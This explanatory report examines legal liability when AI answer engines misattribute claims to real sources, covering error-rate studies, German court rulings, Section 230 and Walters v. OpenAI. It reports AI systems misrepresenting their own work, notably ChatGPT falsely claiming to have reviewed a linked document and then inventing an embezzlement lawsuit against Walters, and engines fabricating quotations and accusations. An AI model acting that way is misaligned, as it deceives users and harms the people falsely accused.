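# Legal duties of accuracy for AI systems that attribute claims to real sources

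## What is a misattribution by an AI answer engine, and how common is it?

An answer engine is an AI service that writes its own answer to a question, usually with links or named sources. Examples include chatbots with a search function, such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results. Google reports that more than 2 billion people see these summaries (quoted in Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*). A conventional search engine lists pages that others have published, whereas an answer engine writes a statement itself and credits it to a source such as a newspaper or court document. The answer contains a misattribution if that source never made the statement or made a different one.

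Many readers will never discover a misattribution, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. In the Reuters Institute's annual survey, 10% of respondents now get news from chatbots, up three points in a year, as Advanced Television reported in *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). Courts in the United States and Europe have started to decide who can sue over a misattribution and under which law. They also have to decide whether a notice such as "AI may make mistakes" defeats the claim.

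Suppose a user asks an answer engine about a doctor. The answer cites a newspaper, by name, for the claim that a regulator fined the doctor for faking data in a drug trial. The newspaper never printed such a story, and no regulator fined the doctor. The user believes the answer and cancels a contract with the doctor.

Three parties could bring a claim here. The doctor has lost income and reputation. The newspaper has been named as the source of an accusation it never made, and readers may blame it. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), cites BBC survey research in which 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of the news contained errors. The user acted on a falsehood and may now owe the doctor money for breaking the contract.

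### How an answer gets its sources

The engine first turns the question into search queries, fetches documents and passes their text to a language model, a step that engineers call retrieval. The model then writes a reply using both the fetched text and what it learned in training. Engines differ in when they attach citations. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) distinguishes three designs. In Perplexity and ChatGPT's search mode, the model inserts source markers as it writes. Claude's search mode selects passages first and then has the model write from those passages only. In other systems, the model finishes its reply and a separate program then looks for pages that seem to support it, so a sentence with no basis can still be given a citation.

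Errors can begin at the first step, when the system retrieves the wrong document. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC stories to six chatbots in February 2026. They had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had found too little relevant material, or none. In another 32.7%, it had found a different source on the same topic, with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant seafarers as 7%, but chatbots answered from English-language pages that put it at 10–12%. Those answers were wrong about the BBC article but may have accurately reported the pages the chatbots read.

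An answer engine can also treat two people or organisations as one. Suzgun and colleagues traced 4.5% of the errors to a fact attached to the wrong entity. For example, if a regulator had fined one doctor, an answer about another doctor with the same surname could include the fine.

An answer engine may also cite a document for a claim that the document does not support. One AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' sample stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the AXS platform, but none of the pages it cited mentioned AXS. Such a claim may still be true. If it is false as well as unsupported, it is a hallucination. Misreadings of a correct source made up only 3.3% of the errors in the BBC test, but the questions in that test had short factual answers. An engine that writes several paragraphs has far more room to add unsupported claims.

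Finally, the cited document may not exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten AI systems. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The average was higher for "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, than for ordinary search chatbots (10.7% against 4.8%). Rao and colleagues suspect that the models combine pieces of real addresses into plausible new ones, but they could not inspect the systems to confirm this.

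This last failure is easy to catch. When the same researchers gave three models an 83-line program that checks links, dead links fell to under 1% of the addresses cited. But the program confirms only that a page exists, and it is harder to test whether the page supports the sentence that cites it.

### Four kinds of misattribution

The doctor's case is a false claim about a person, credited to a real source. Real examples can be less dramatic. When a German broadcaster asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, Perplexity answered that the news programme Tagesschau describes his rule as "authoritarian and illiberal". The EBU reviewers found no such description on the Tagesschau page that Perplexity cited.

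An engine can also attribute invented or altered quotations to someone. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity produced a section headed "Key Quotes", in which the union leader Sharon Graham was quoted as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The cited BBC article quoted her as saying that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". The meaning is roughly the same, but Graham never said the words Perplexity put in quotation marks. A second quotation, credited to a city council spokesperson, appears to be invented.

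Sometimes the engine invents an entire article and puts a publisher's name on it, which is one of the allegations in publishers' suit against the AI company Cohere. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK was among the broadcasters that found credible-looking links to nonexistent pages, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. NRK worried that a reader who followed such a link would think the broadcaster had quietly taken a story down.

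In the remaining kind of misattribution, the AI cites a real document but misreports its contents. Asked about Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction was quashed after 38 years, ChatGPT stated that the police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who reviewed the answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and expected it to bring an editorial complaint.

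These kinds of misattribution can overlap. If the answer about the doctor included a headline and a link to a page that the newspaper never published, it would cite an invented article as well as make a false claim about a person, and the newspaper would have a stronger grievance.

### How often it happens

Reported error rates for answer engines range from a few per cent to more than 90%, largely because researchers have counted different things. The most important distinction is between a wrong answer, which states something false, and an unsupported citation, where the cited page does not support the sentence, whether or not the sentence is true.

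Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested AI Overviews for the *New York Times* and found that they often gave the right answer but included claims their cited sources did not support. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the test covered 4,326 Google searches, in one round in October and another in February. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI compiled. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports on the 1,609 Overviews from the later round that Oumi could assess. About 91% contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully backed by the cited text. Another 52% were right but included at least one claim that the sources did not support.

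The same test suggests that the two rates can move in opposite directions. Oumi could compare 158 questions across both rounds, and Google had switched to a newer model between them. Wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, while right answers with an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Decoder gives the last two figures as shares of the correct answers, but in Webb's breakdown they are shares of all 158. The sample is small. Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes" and objected that SimpleQA does not resemble what people search for.

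Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, avoided that objection by using searches that were trending on Google. They ran 55,393 of these searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 Overviews. Of the 98,020 individual claims they checked, 11.0% lacked proper support: no cited page mentioned the claim (7.0%), a cited page contradicted it (2.7%), or the cited pages disagreed with one another (1.4%). Oumi's figure for unsupported claims was about a third. Much of the gap is probably because Oumi checked each claim only against the passages that Google's links point to, while the Washington University team searched the full text of every cited page they could read. The team's queries were also easier. Their 11% figure is the better estimate for an ordinary searcher.

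That rate may even be too high, because the team could not read social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. But because the average Overview contains about 13 claims, 58% of the Overviews had at least one claim that failed the check. The credibility of the cited sites had little bearing on how faithfully the Overviews reported them, so a respected newspaper's name next to a claim is weak evidence that the newspaper published it.

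Chatbots did worse than this on news in 2025. For the EBU study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June of that year. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. Significant sourcing problems were more common, at 31%, though this category includes answers with no source as well as answers with a false one. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for each of the other two. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% got them significantly wrong.

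The study's design may have inflated the sourcing figures. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU itself suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster even when it had no page to link to. The reviewers also worked for the organisations being cited. Among answers that the BBC reviewed, however, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

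The highest rates come from *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2025. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, pasted an excerpt from each article into eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. The excerpts were easy to trace, since an ordinary Google search returned the original of every one within its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. Few people use an answer engine this way, and the researchers ran each query once, so the 60% does not predict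 how often an everyday answer will be wrong. The test does isolate the ability to identify a text's source, which is the skill that matters for attribution.

Newer chatbots answer far more accurately. In the February 2026 test, Suzgun and colleagues measured an average of 88.1% on multiple-choice questions about that day's news, with the best model at 95.6%. In a one-day check without answer options, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower. More worryingly, models that had scored 88–96% dropped to between 19% and 70% when the researchers slipped a false detail into the question, and the weakest model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. A user who asks "Why did the regulator fine this doctor?" has already supplied the accusation, and the engine may simply add reasons and a source.

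None of these studies counts how often an engine does what it did in the doctor's case, crediting a damaging falsehood about a named person to a source that never published it. The nearest measurements are the 12% of answers with quotations that significantly misquote a source and the 2.7% of Overview claims that a cited page contradicts. Most of those errors will have harmed nobody's reputation, so the true rate is probably much lower. With billions of users, even a very low rate would give many people grounds for complaint.

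### What a disclaimer might do

Google prints the line "AI responses may include mistakes" under its AI-written search answers. A disclaimer like this, on the screen or in the terms of service, is accurate on the evidence above, but its legal effect is much less certain. As a contract term, it might bind the user who agreed to it, but the doctor and the newspaper agreed to nothing. It might lead a reasonable person to read the accusation as a guess rather than a report of fact, which is the issue in the defamation case Keene v. Google. In the BBC's research, though, just over a third of UK adults say they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, so many actual readers do not treat its answers as guesses. A company might cite the notice as proof that it took care, and an opponent might answer that it proves the company knew about the errors. The notice might make it unreasonable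 for the user to cancel a contract without first checking the newspaper's website. Or it might have no effect, because the law imposes some duties that no notice can remove.

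## Does the law treat an AI answer as the company's own statement?

Before a court considers a disclaimer, it has to decide whether the company behind the answer engine made the statement. If an answer's accusation against a doctor counts as the company's own words, the doctor can sue the company much as they would sue a newspaper. The company can claim the protection that search engines have had since the 1990s if the answer counts as a display of other people's words. In the fullest ruling so far, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) held on 28 May 2026 that an AI Overview was Google's own statement. Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view of the same product. The question remains open in the United States.

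### Why search engines are not liable for the pages they list

A search engine could not realistically check the billions of pages it lists. If a page defames someone, the victim can usually sue its author, so legislators and judges have been reluctant to make the search engine pay as well.

Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. In 1997, in Zeran v. America Online, a federal appeals court held that this protection applies even when a service leaves a defamatory post up after the victim has reported it.

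The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation, attaches more conditions. Under Article 6, a company that stores content for its users is not liable for it while it does not know that the content is illegal, if it acts quickly once it finds out. Lawyers call this "notice and takedown". This protection covers only information that someone else supplied. Article 6(4) also allows a court to order the company to end an infringement, even when it owes no damages.

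German courts have their own rule for search engines, which LG München I summarised before deciding whether it applied. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine need not check pages before listing them and must act only after a specific complaint about a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that the internet would be unusable without search engines and that a general duty to check would threaten their existence. It added that a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages, so it cannot easily find out whether an accusation is true.

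In an earlier ruling, from 2013, the Federal Court held that Google's autocomplete suggestions, the search terms offered as a user types, were Google's own content because its program had formed the word combinations. But Google had to act only once it learned of a possible violation. Under German law, a company can therefore be the author of a text without having to check it in advance.

### The Munich case

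The case (26 O 869/26) concerned a publishing house and a second publisher that belongs to it. The publishing house has twelve brands and an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and the second publisher produces books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. On 20 January 2026, a search for "Verlagshaus24" and the German word for "scam", a term that Google's autocomplete suggested, produced an AI Overview. It began with "Yes" and stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. According to the Overview, the company lured customers into subscriptions, demanded money from people who had already paid and kept changing its name so that nobody could trace it. The Overview advised readers under the heading "What you can do" not to pay unjustified demands, and ended by urging extreme caution.

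Six days later, another search produced a different text with similar accusations. According to this one, Verlagshaus24 was also known as Medienverlag24 and billed people for "Premium Gold Packages" after phone calls that many of them could not remember.

Google's system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. Both Overviews tied them to Medienverlag24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH, and the publishers produced an affidavit that they had no connection with either. Both Overviews also cited a law firm's article, which warned about someone else and never mentioned the publishers. The law firm was in the same position as the newspaper in the doctor's case.

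The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter and an email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. The lawyers then used the form, but a search on 10 February still returned similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment the Overviews had changed, and one now included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

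Google argued that it was acting purely as a search engine, automatically displaying information from other people's websites, and so had to act only on an obvious violation. It said the complaints had not shown one. It also pointed to bad customer reviews and forum posts about the publishers, which mentioned unfulfilled subscriptions, unjustified reminders and name changes.

### Why the court held Google responsible

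The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) classed Google as a "direct interferer", the German legal term for someone whose own conduct causes the harm. A court can issue an injunction against a direct interferer without finding it at fault. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a comment on a University of Oxford law blog, Vetrugno writes that the falsehood in the case was ordinary but the theory of liability was not.

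The court looked first at the text of the Overview, which went beyond links and excerpts. The Overview answered the query with a "Yes", arranged the accusations under headings that appeared on none of the linked pages, and added advice. The court reasoned that Google was responsible for this text because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence the AI's algorithms.

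The court gave most weight to the claims that appeared in no source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of switching between those companies' names. Google's system had produced those claims, so they could not be other people's content.

The Federal Court's reasons for protecting search engines did not carry over to AI Overviews. Google cannot investigate whether a stranger's website is accurate, but it can compare its own text with the pages the text draws on, without contacting anyone. The internet also does not depend on AI Overviews, because ordinary links already make the amount of data manageable. Google suggested at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence. The autocomplete ruling did not help Google either, because autocomplete suggests a question, while the Overview had given an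 answer.

Google's best argument was that reasonable users can see from the links that an Overview summarises other people's pages, and know that they should not trust AI blindly and have to check. The court replied that the links could not show that the content was other people's, because the most damaging part of it was on none of the linked pages. It also said that people are not normally excused for a false statement just because readers could disprove it by further research. German courts already hold newspapers responsible for front-page headlines that make sense on their own, because many people read no further, and they apply the same rule to teasers on websites. The Overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to open every link.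 Since the court found no warning in the text, it did not have to decide what difference a prominent warning would have made.

It was also concerned that victims would have nobody to sue. The publishers could not sue the law firm or the other websites, because none of them had made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims of false claims that take some work to disprove would have no remedy. This argument is strong in cases of misattribution, because the usual case for shielding a search engine assumes that someone else wrote the claim, which isn't true when the engine invents it.

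The court remarked that it might be worth requiring a complaint before Google has to check a particular statement, but did not decide this because the publishers had complained twice. It did reject the limit to obvious violations. Once someone complains, Google has to compare the Overview with its sources, which the court found it had failed to do. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that this part of the judgment may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an Overview is. A complaints process would be much easier for a company to manage than strict liability for every new sentence.

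The court also required Google to show that factual claims were true if they seriously damaged the publishers' reputation, and comments by unknown users on review sites were not enough. It gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had generated the opinion and no person at Google held it as a conviction. Google has some reason to complain that the court treated the Overview as its own statement for liability but hardly as its speech for free expression.

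### What the injunction requires

The order is an interim injunction, a fast remedy that courts grant before any full trial, and it awards no damages. It forbids Google to make or spread eight of the ten statements that the first publisher had challenged, as the two Overviews presented them. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for the company's managers. The court granted the injunction even though Google had already stopped showing the texts, because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached and its own account of the system did not rule out that the algorithms would produce the same claims again.

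The Munich Regional Court I refused to ban the other two statements. One was that the publisher worked with a debt collection agency. The court did not consider this damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The other was that the publisher sold subscriptions in a dubious way. The court found that neither Overview contained this statement, although the first Overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends by describing a "known scheme" of selling subscriptions this way. The court also declined to limit the injunction to Germany, because other EU countries have to recognise its decisions.

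Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* quotes the company's argument that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors, not the foundational way AI Overviews displays web content", and notes that Google did not explain how to distinguish the two. The higher court in Munich appears not to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026. German procedure does not allow a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice in injunction proceedings of this kind, so a definitive German ruling would have to come from an ordinary lawsuit, which could take years.

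### Does the Berlin decision contradict it?

On 1 June 2026 LG Berlin II (2026), one of Berlin's regional courts, rejected an application against Google by a company in a perfume and cosmetics group (case 52 O 62/26 eV). When users asked Google for "scent twins" of the company's perfumes, meaning cheap imitations, AI Overviews and Google's chat-style AI Mode listed them and linked to their sellers. The company wanted the court to stop Google from naming its brands in such answers. It relied on trademark and unfair competition law, and the outcome did not depend on whether the answers were false or misreported their sources. The company also made clear it was not suing Google for ignoring a complaint.

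Under EU trademark law, a company infringes a trademark only if it uses the name in its own commercial communication and has control over that use. LG Berlin II found that Google met neither condition. It held that a reasonably attentive user sees that Google has merely created a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own. The court thought this would be true even if the text did not expressly refer to its sources. It also found that Google did not control what the answers contained, which depended on what other people had published and how well it matched the query. Advertisements for imitation perfumes above some of the AI Overviews did not change the outcome. The unfair competition claim failed because a perfume seller and a search engine do not compete, and Google earned nothing from the links inside the answers.

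Much of the apparent conflict comes from the different legal tests. A newspaper that names a perfume in an article is not using the trademark to sell perfume, but it is still responsible for what it publishes about the perfume's maker. Similarly, Google could avoid trademark liability for an Overview and still be liable for defamation over the same text. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's commentary, reconciles the decisions by comparing the texts. The perfume answers largely stayed within what the ordinary search results contained, whereas the Munich Overview contained evaluations, advice and invented claims. On this reading, a court is more likely to treat a text as the company's own the further it moves from its sources.

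The two courts still disagreed about how readers understand the same product and who controls its content. The Munich judges thought readers see a finished answer from a system that only Google can influence. The Berlin judges thought readers see a summary of other people's pages, over which Google has no decisive influence. If a later court applied the Berlin view in defamation law, Google would have a good defence whenever an Overview accurately repeats a false accusation from a website.

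Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. It argues that search engines have always ranked and organised information automatically, so it is not obvious why putting the results into sentences should change their legal position. It also warns that treating every answer as the company's own statement could lead companies to block too much. The first argument is somewhat persuasive for accurate summaries, but much less so for misattributions. LG Berlin II excused Google because the answers depended on what third parties had published, and in the doctor's case no third party had published the accusation. The same may be true of many unsupported claims the Washington University team found in AI Overviews.

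The Munich court also held Google responsible for accusations against the publishers that may have come from real customer reviews, such as unanswered letters and paid digital content that customers could not open. It reasoned that Google had formulated these statements itself and that the reviews did not contain them in those words. The court did not need to go this far to deal with invented claims, and its reasoning, taken literally, would make Google answerable for almost any paraphrase. This part of the judgment conflicts most directly with the Berlin decision, and an appeal court could narrow it without disturbing the rest.

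### Two other German rulings

A shorter Hamburg decision supports the Munich view. On 23 September 2025, LG Hamburg (2025) issued an interim injunction over a post on the social network X by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies the applicant as Campact, a German campaigning organisation. Grok's post, a reply to a user, listed Campact among organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state money. It claimed that Campact received a high share of its funding from the federal budget, and named Tagesschau and reports of the German parliament as sources. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

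LG Hamburg held that users would read the post as a statement of fact even though an AI had written it, especially since Grok described its own statements as fact-based. It also held that the company running the account had adopted the post by presenting it there. The order is a weak precedent, though, because its reasoning on AI takes up three short paragraphs, the court held no oral hearing, and xAI submitted nothing to show that the claim was true. The court also did not examine whether Tagesschau had ever reported the claim. And a public post on a company's own account looks more like publishing than an answer to one user in a private chat does.

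The Munich Regional Court I had already addressed responsibility for a chatbot's output when the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court held OpenAI responsible, rather than the users who typed the prompts. The court reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the training data and built and run the system, while the prompts merely triggered the output. That reasoning would weaken any defence that a user invited the accusation by asking a leading question. OpenAI said it would appeal. Copyright liability, however, depends on who reproduced a work, which is a different question from who asserted a fact.

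All of these decisions come from regional courts, so they do not bind other courts in Germany or elsewhere in Europe. They also give the operator of an answer engine little to rely on when its answers make claims that no source contains.

### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

In the United States, Section 230 protects a company from liability for information that another content provider supplied. The outcome therefore depends on whether the company helped to create or develop the information, which would make it a content provider itself. Several providers can be responsible for the same statement, so a newspaper's involvement would not necessarily protect the answer engine.

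The argument against protection is that a language model generates the words of its answer, and the company built and runs the model. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), a leading case on what "development" means, a federal appeals court held that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Google would fare badly under that test on the Munich facts, because the defamatory part was the connection between the publishers and the other companies, which no website had supplied.

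Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have both said that it does not cover generative AI, but courts give little weight to what legislators say decades later. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in Gonzalez v. Google that the statute might not protect AI-written text, but the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

The best counter-argument comes from the definitions in Section 230, which covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". A digest is a summary, so Congress seems to have expected some protected services to condense what others had written. If Section 230 stopped applying as soon as software rephrased a page, that part of the definition would have little effect.

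Some older rulings on search engines support the same conclusion. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), a Google search result had joined fragments of a page listing two unrelated court cases, which made it look as if Colin O'Kroley had been involved in a case of indecency with a child. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, even though Google had left the result up after O'Kroley complained. In Marshall's Locksmith v. Google (2019), another appeals court protected search engines that had turned false addresses from fraudulent locksmiths into pins on a map, because the underlying information came from the locksmiths.

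The company behind an answer engine could argue that it does the same with sentences, because websites supply the facts, the user supplies the question, and the model only changes the form. This is a serious argument when the answer accurately summarizes a defamatory article, but a much weaker one when the model hallucinates. The misleading words in O'Kroley came from the page, and fraudsters provided the false information in Marshall's Locksmith, but no website or user provided the claim that a regulator had fined the doctor.

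A leading question makes it a little harder to treat the answer as the company's own statement, because the company can say that the accusation came from the user. But if the engine adds reasons, a date and the name of a newspaper, it has supplied most of what makes the accusation believable, and the company would struggle to describe those details as someone else's information.

Section 230, as worded, probably does not protect a company whose answer engine invents a claim and credits it to a real source. It probably does protect verbatim excerpts, while faithful paraphrases may or may not be protected. As of late 2026, no American court appears to have directly decided the point, and bills in Congress would settle it. Google has not conceded it. Google assumed that AI output can be defamatory when it asked a court to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit, but only for that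 motion, so it can still argue otherwise later.

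## Does a warning that answers may be wrong stop them from being defamatory?

A company that is legally responsible for the words of an answer can still argue that no sensible reader would have believed them. OpenAI and Google have both argued this in American courts, citing the warnings they show users. OpenAI won in Georgia in May 2025. Google lost an initial ruling in Illinois in September 2026, when a federal judge found the Georgia case too different to support its argument. The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI's win depended heavily on one unusually well-informed reader.

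### What a defamed person has to prove

*Defamation in the AI Era*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists four elements of defamation in American law. The statement must be a false statement of fact about a person; the defendant must have communicated it to someone other than that person; the defendant must have been at fault, meaning at least negligent; and the statement must have harmed the person's reputation. Many states presume harm from certain accusations, such as an accusation of crime.

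The doctor from the earlier example could easily meet some of these requirements. Communication requires only one reader, and regulators' records would show that nobody fined the doctor. A disclaimer mainly bears on the requirement of a statement of fact. Courts in Georgia, for example, ask whether a reasonable reader could understand the words "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff" in context, which includes any warning on the page.

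### Why expressing doubt does not excuse an accusation

Defamation law dealt with warnings of this kind long before AI. Someone who says "I don't know if this is true, but I heard that he steals from his clients" has still accused a man of theft. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, a person who repeats a libel can be liable even after expressly saying they do not believe it.

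A newspaper that calls a named man a child molester cannot escape a lawsuit by adding that the report might be inaccurate. A general front-page notice that the paper sometimes makes mistakes would help it even less. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, the law professor Eugene Volokh applies this rule to AI. The rule makes sense because people act on accusations they only half believe. A patient who reads that a regulator may have fined a doctor for faking data will probably find another doctor rather than investigate.

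The law allows people to pass on doubtful accusations in a few situations. Some American courts protect neutral reports of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organisation has made against a public figure. A person may also warn a friend or relative about a rumour that threatens them. Volokh points out that nobody would need these exceptions if a warning were enough. The exceptions would not help much with misattribution, since they cover people who pass on what someone else actually said.

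Parody is different because it makes no factual claim. The preacher Jerry Falwell lost a libel claim over a mock advertisement in *Hustler* magazine that described him preaching drunk and having sex with his mother in an outhouse. Calvert (2025) recounts in *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation* that the jury concluded no reasonable reader would take the advertisement as fact. Opinions can escape liability for a similar reason. If a company says that in its opinion a rival has sued only to avoid paying a bill, readers take that as one side's view of a dispute.

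Even labeling a work "fiction" does not always stop it from being defamatory. In Smith v. Stewart (2008), a Georgia appeals court held that a novel can be defamatory if readers could reasonably take a passage as describing a real person and real events. AI companies do not go as far as calling their products fiction, which Volokh notes would be bad for business. They advertise their answers as useful while admitting that some are wrong, as newspapers do with their articles.

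### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio show about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of the gun news site AmmoLand, was looking into a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had its press release and a copy of the complaint, and had been friends with Walters for more than ten years.

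OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the conversation from chat logs. Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them correctly. He then started a new chat, pasted in a link to the complaint and asked for a list of the accusations against the defendant. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. That was true of GPT-3.5, the version Riehl was using, which also had little information about events after 2021.

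Riehl pasted the link again. This time ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. When Riehl asked once more whether it could read the link, ChatGPT answered yes and named Mark Walters as the defendant.

Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and it had not sued him. When Riehl asked for more, ChatGPT supplied an entire complaint, with a case number, in which the foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb, was suing Walters. Riehl looked up the number and found an unrelated case, then searched online for the scandal and found nothing. When he asked ChatGPT for news reports, it replied that its knowledge stopped in September 2021. He then called Gottlieb, who told him the story was made up. Riehl established this within about an hour and a half, and he never published the accusation.

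OpenAI had warned Riehl in several places. At sign-up, it told users that ChatGPT might generate incorrect information. The terms of use, which Riehl had accepted twice, stated that output might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts" and advised users to check it. A similar warning was visible below the text box throughout the conversation. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave what he called "flat-out fictional" responses.

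Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a law firm's summary, the judge relied on three grounds:

- **Meaning.** Given what Riehl knew and the warnings he had seen, no sensible person in his place would have taken the output as stating "actual facts", so it was not defamatory. In a passage that Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* quotes, Cason wrote that this "alone" was enough to decide the case.
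- **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. His lawyer argued that releasing a system known to invent accusations was careless in itself, but Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, and could not.
- **Damages.** Walters testified that the output had not harmed him. He could not get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

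The evidence about the output's meaning was more mixed than the result suggests. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quoted Riehl's testimony that the output was "very convincing" and that "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl's business partner also thought the accusation might be true. OpenAI acknowledged that Riehl had at one point suspected there was a different, real lawsuit against Walters, but argued that no reasonable user could have read the output that way. A court considering summary judgment must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion, so arguably a jury could have decided what Riehl believed.

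Cason found that a user like Riehl would not have believed the output without trying to verify it. But people try to verify a claim because they understand it as a claim of fact that might be true. Someone who recognised a parody would have no reason to call the head of a foundation to check it. In the older cases, a doubtful accusation still counts as an accusation. Walters made a similar point, without citing those cases, when he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip.

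Some precedent supported OpenAI. It cited a 1981 Georgia decision, Sigmon v. Womack, for the rule that a statement is not defamatory if the people who received it did not take it as factual. It also cited cases in which cautious wording had protected the speaker, including a New York decision about a statement that came with a disclaimer of accuracy. Walters answered that the contested words in those cases were opinions, predictions or advice to be careful. ChatGPT had presented an embezzlement lawsuit as fact, and the warning appeared elsewhere on the screen.

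### How much of the result came from the disclaimer?

Cason relied on two different kinds of context. Every ChatGPT user received the notices in the terms and below the text box. The other context was specific to Riehl. He had received ChatGPT responses stating that it could not open this document and had no information about this period, he had the real complaint, and he knew Walters personally. Dori, a lawyer at Covington, quotes the order's account of evidence from OpenAI's expert that Riehl's prompting and his "choice to ignore ChatGPT's warnings about its limitations" had contributed to the false output.

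OpenAI would very likely have won even without its general notices, because Riehl knew that Walters was not the treasurer and Walters suffered no harm. By contrast, a radio station manager who had never met Walters and was deciding whether to carry his show would have no complaint to compare the answer with and no friend at the foundation to ask. Cason did not have to decide whether the notices alone would be enough in that situation.

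Eric Goldman, a law professor who has little sympathy for Walters, writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on his blog, that if the disclaimers are "sufficient to negate defamation liability, then this litigation genre is moot". Every AI company already uses such disclaimers, so a one-line notice would then bar defamation claims against the whole industry, by private individuals as well as public figures, however much a false answer had harmed them.

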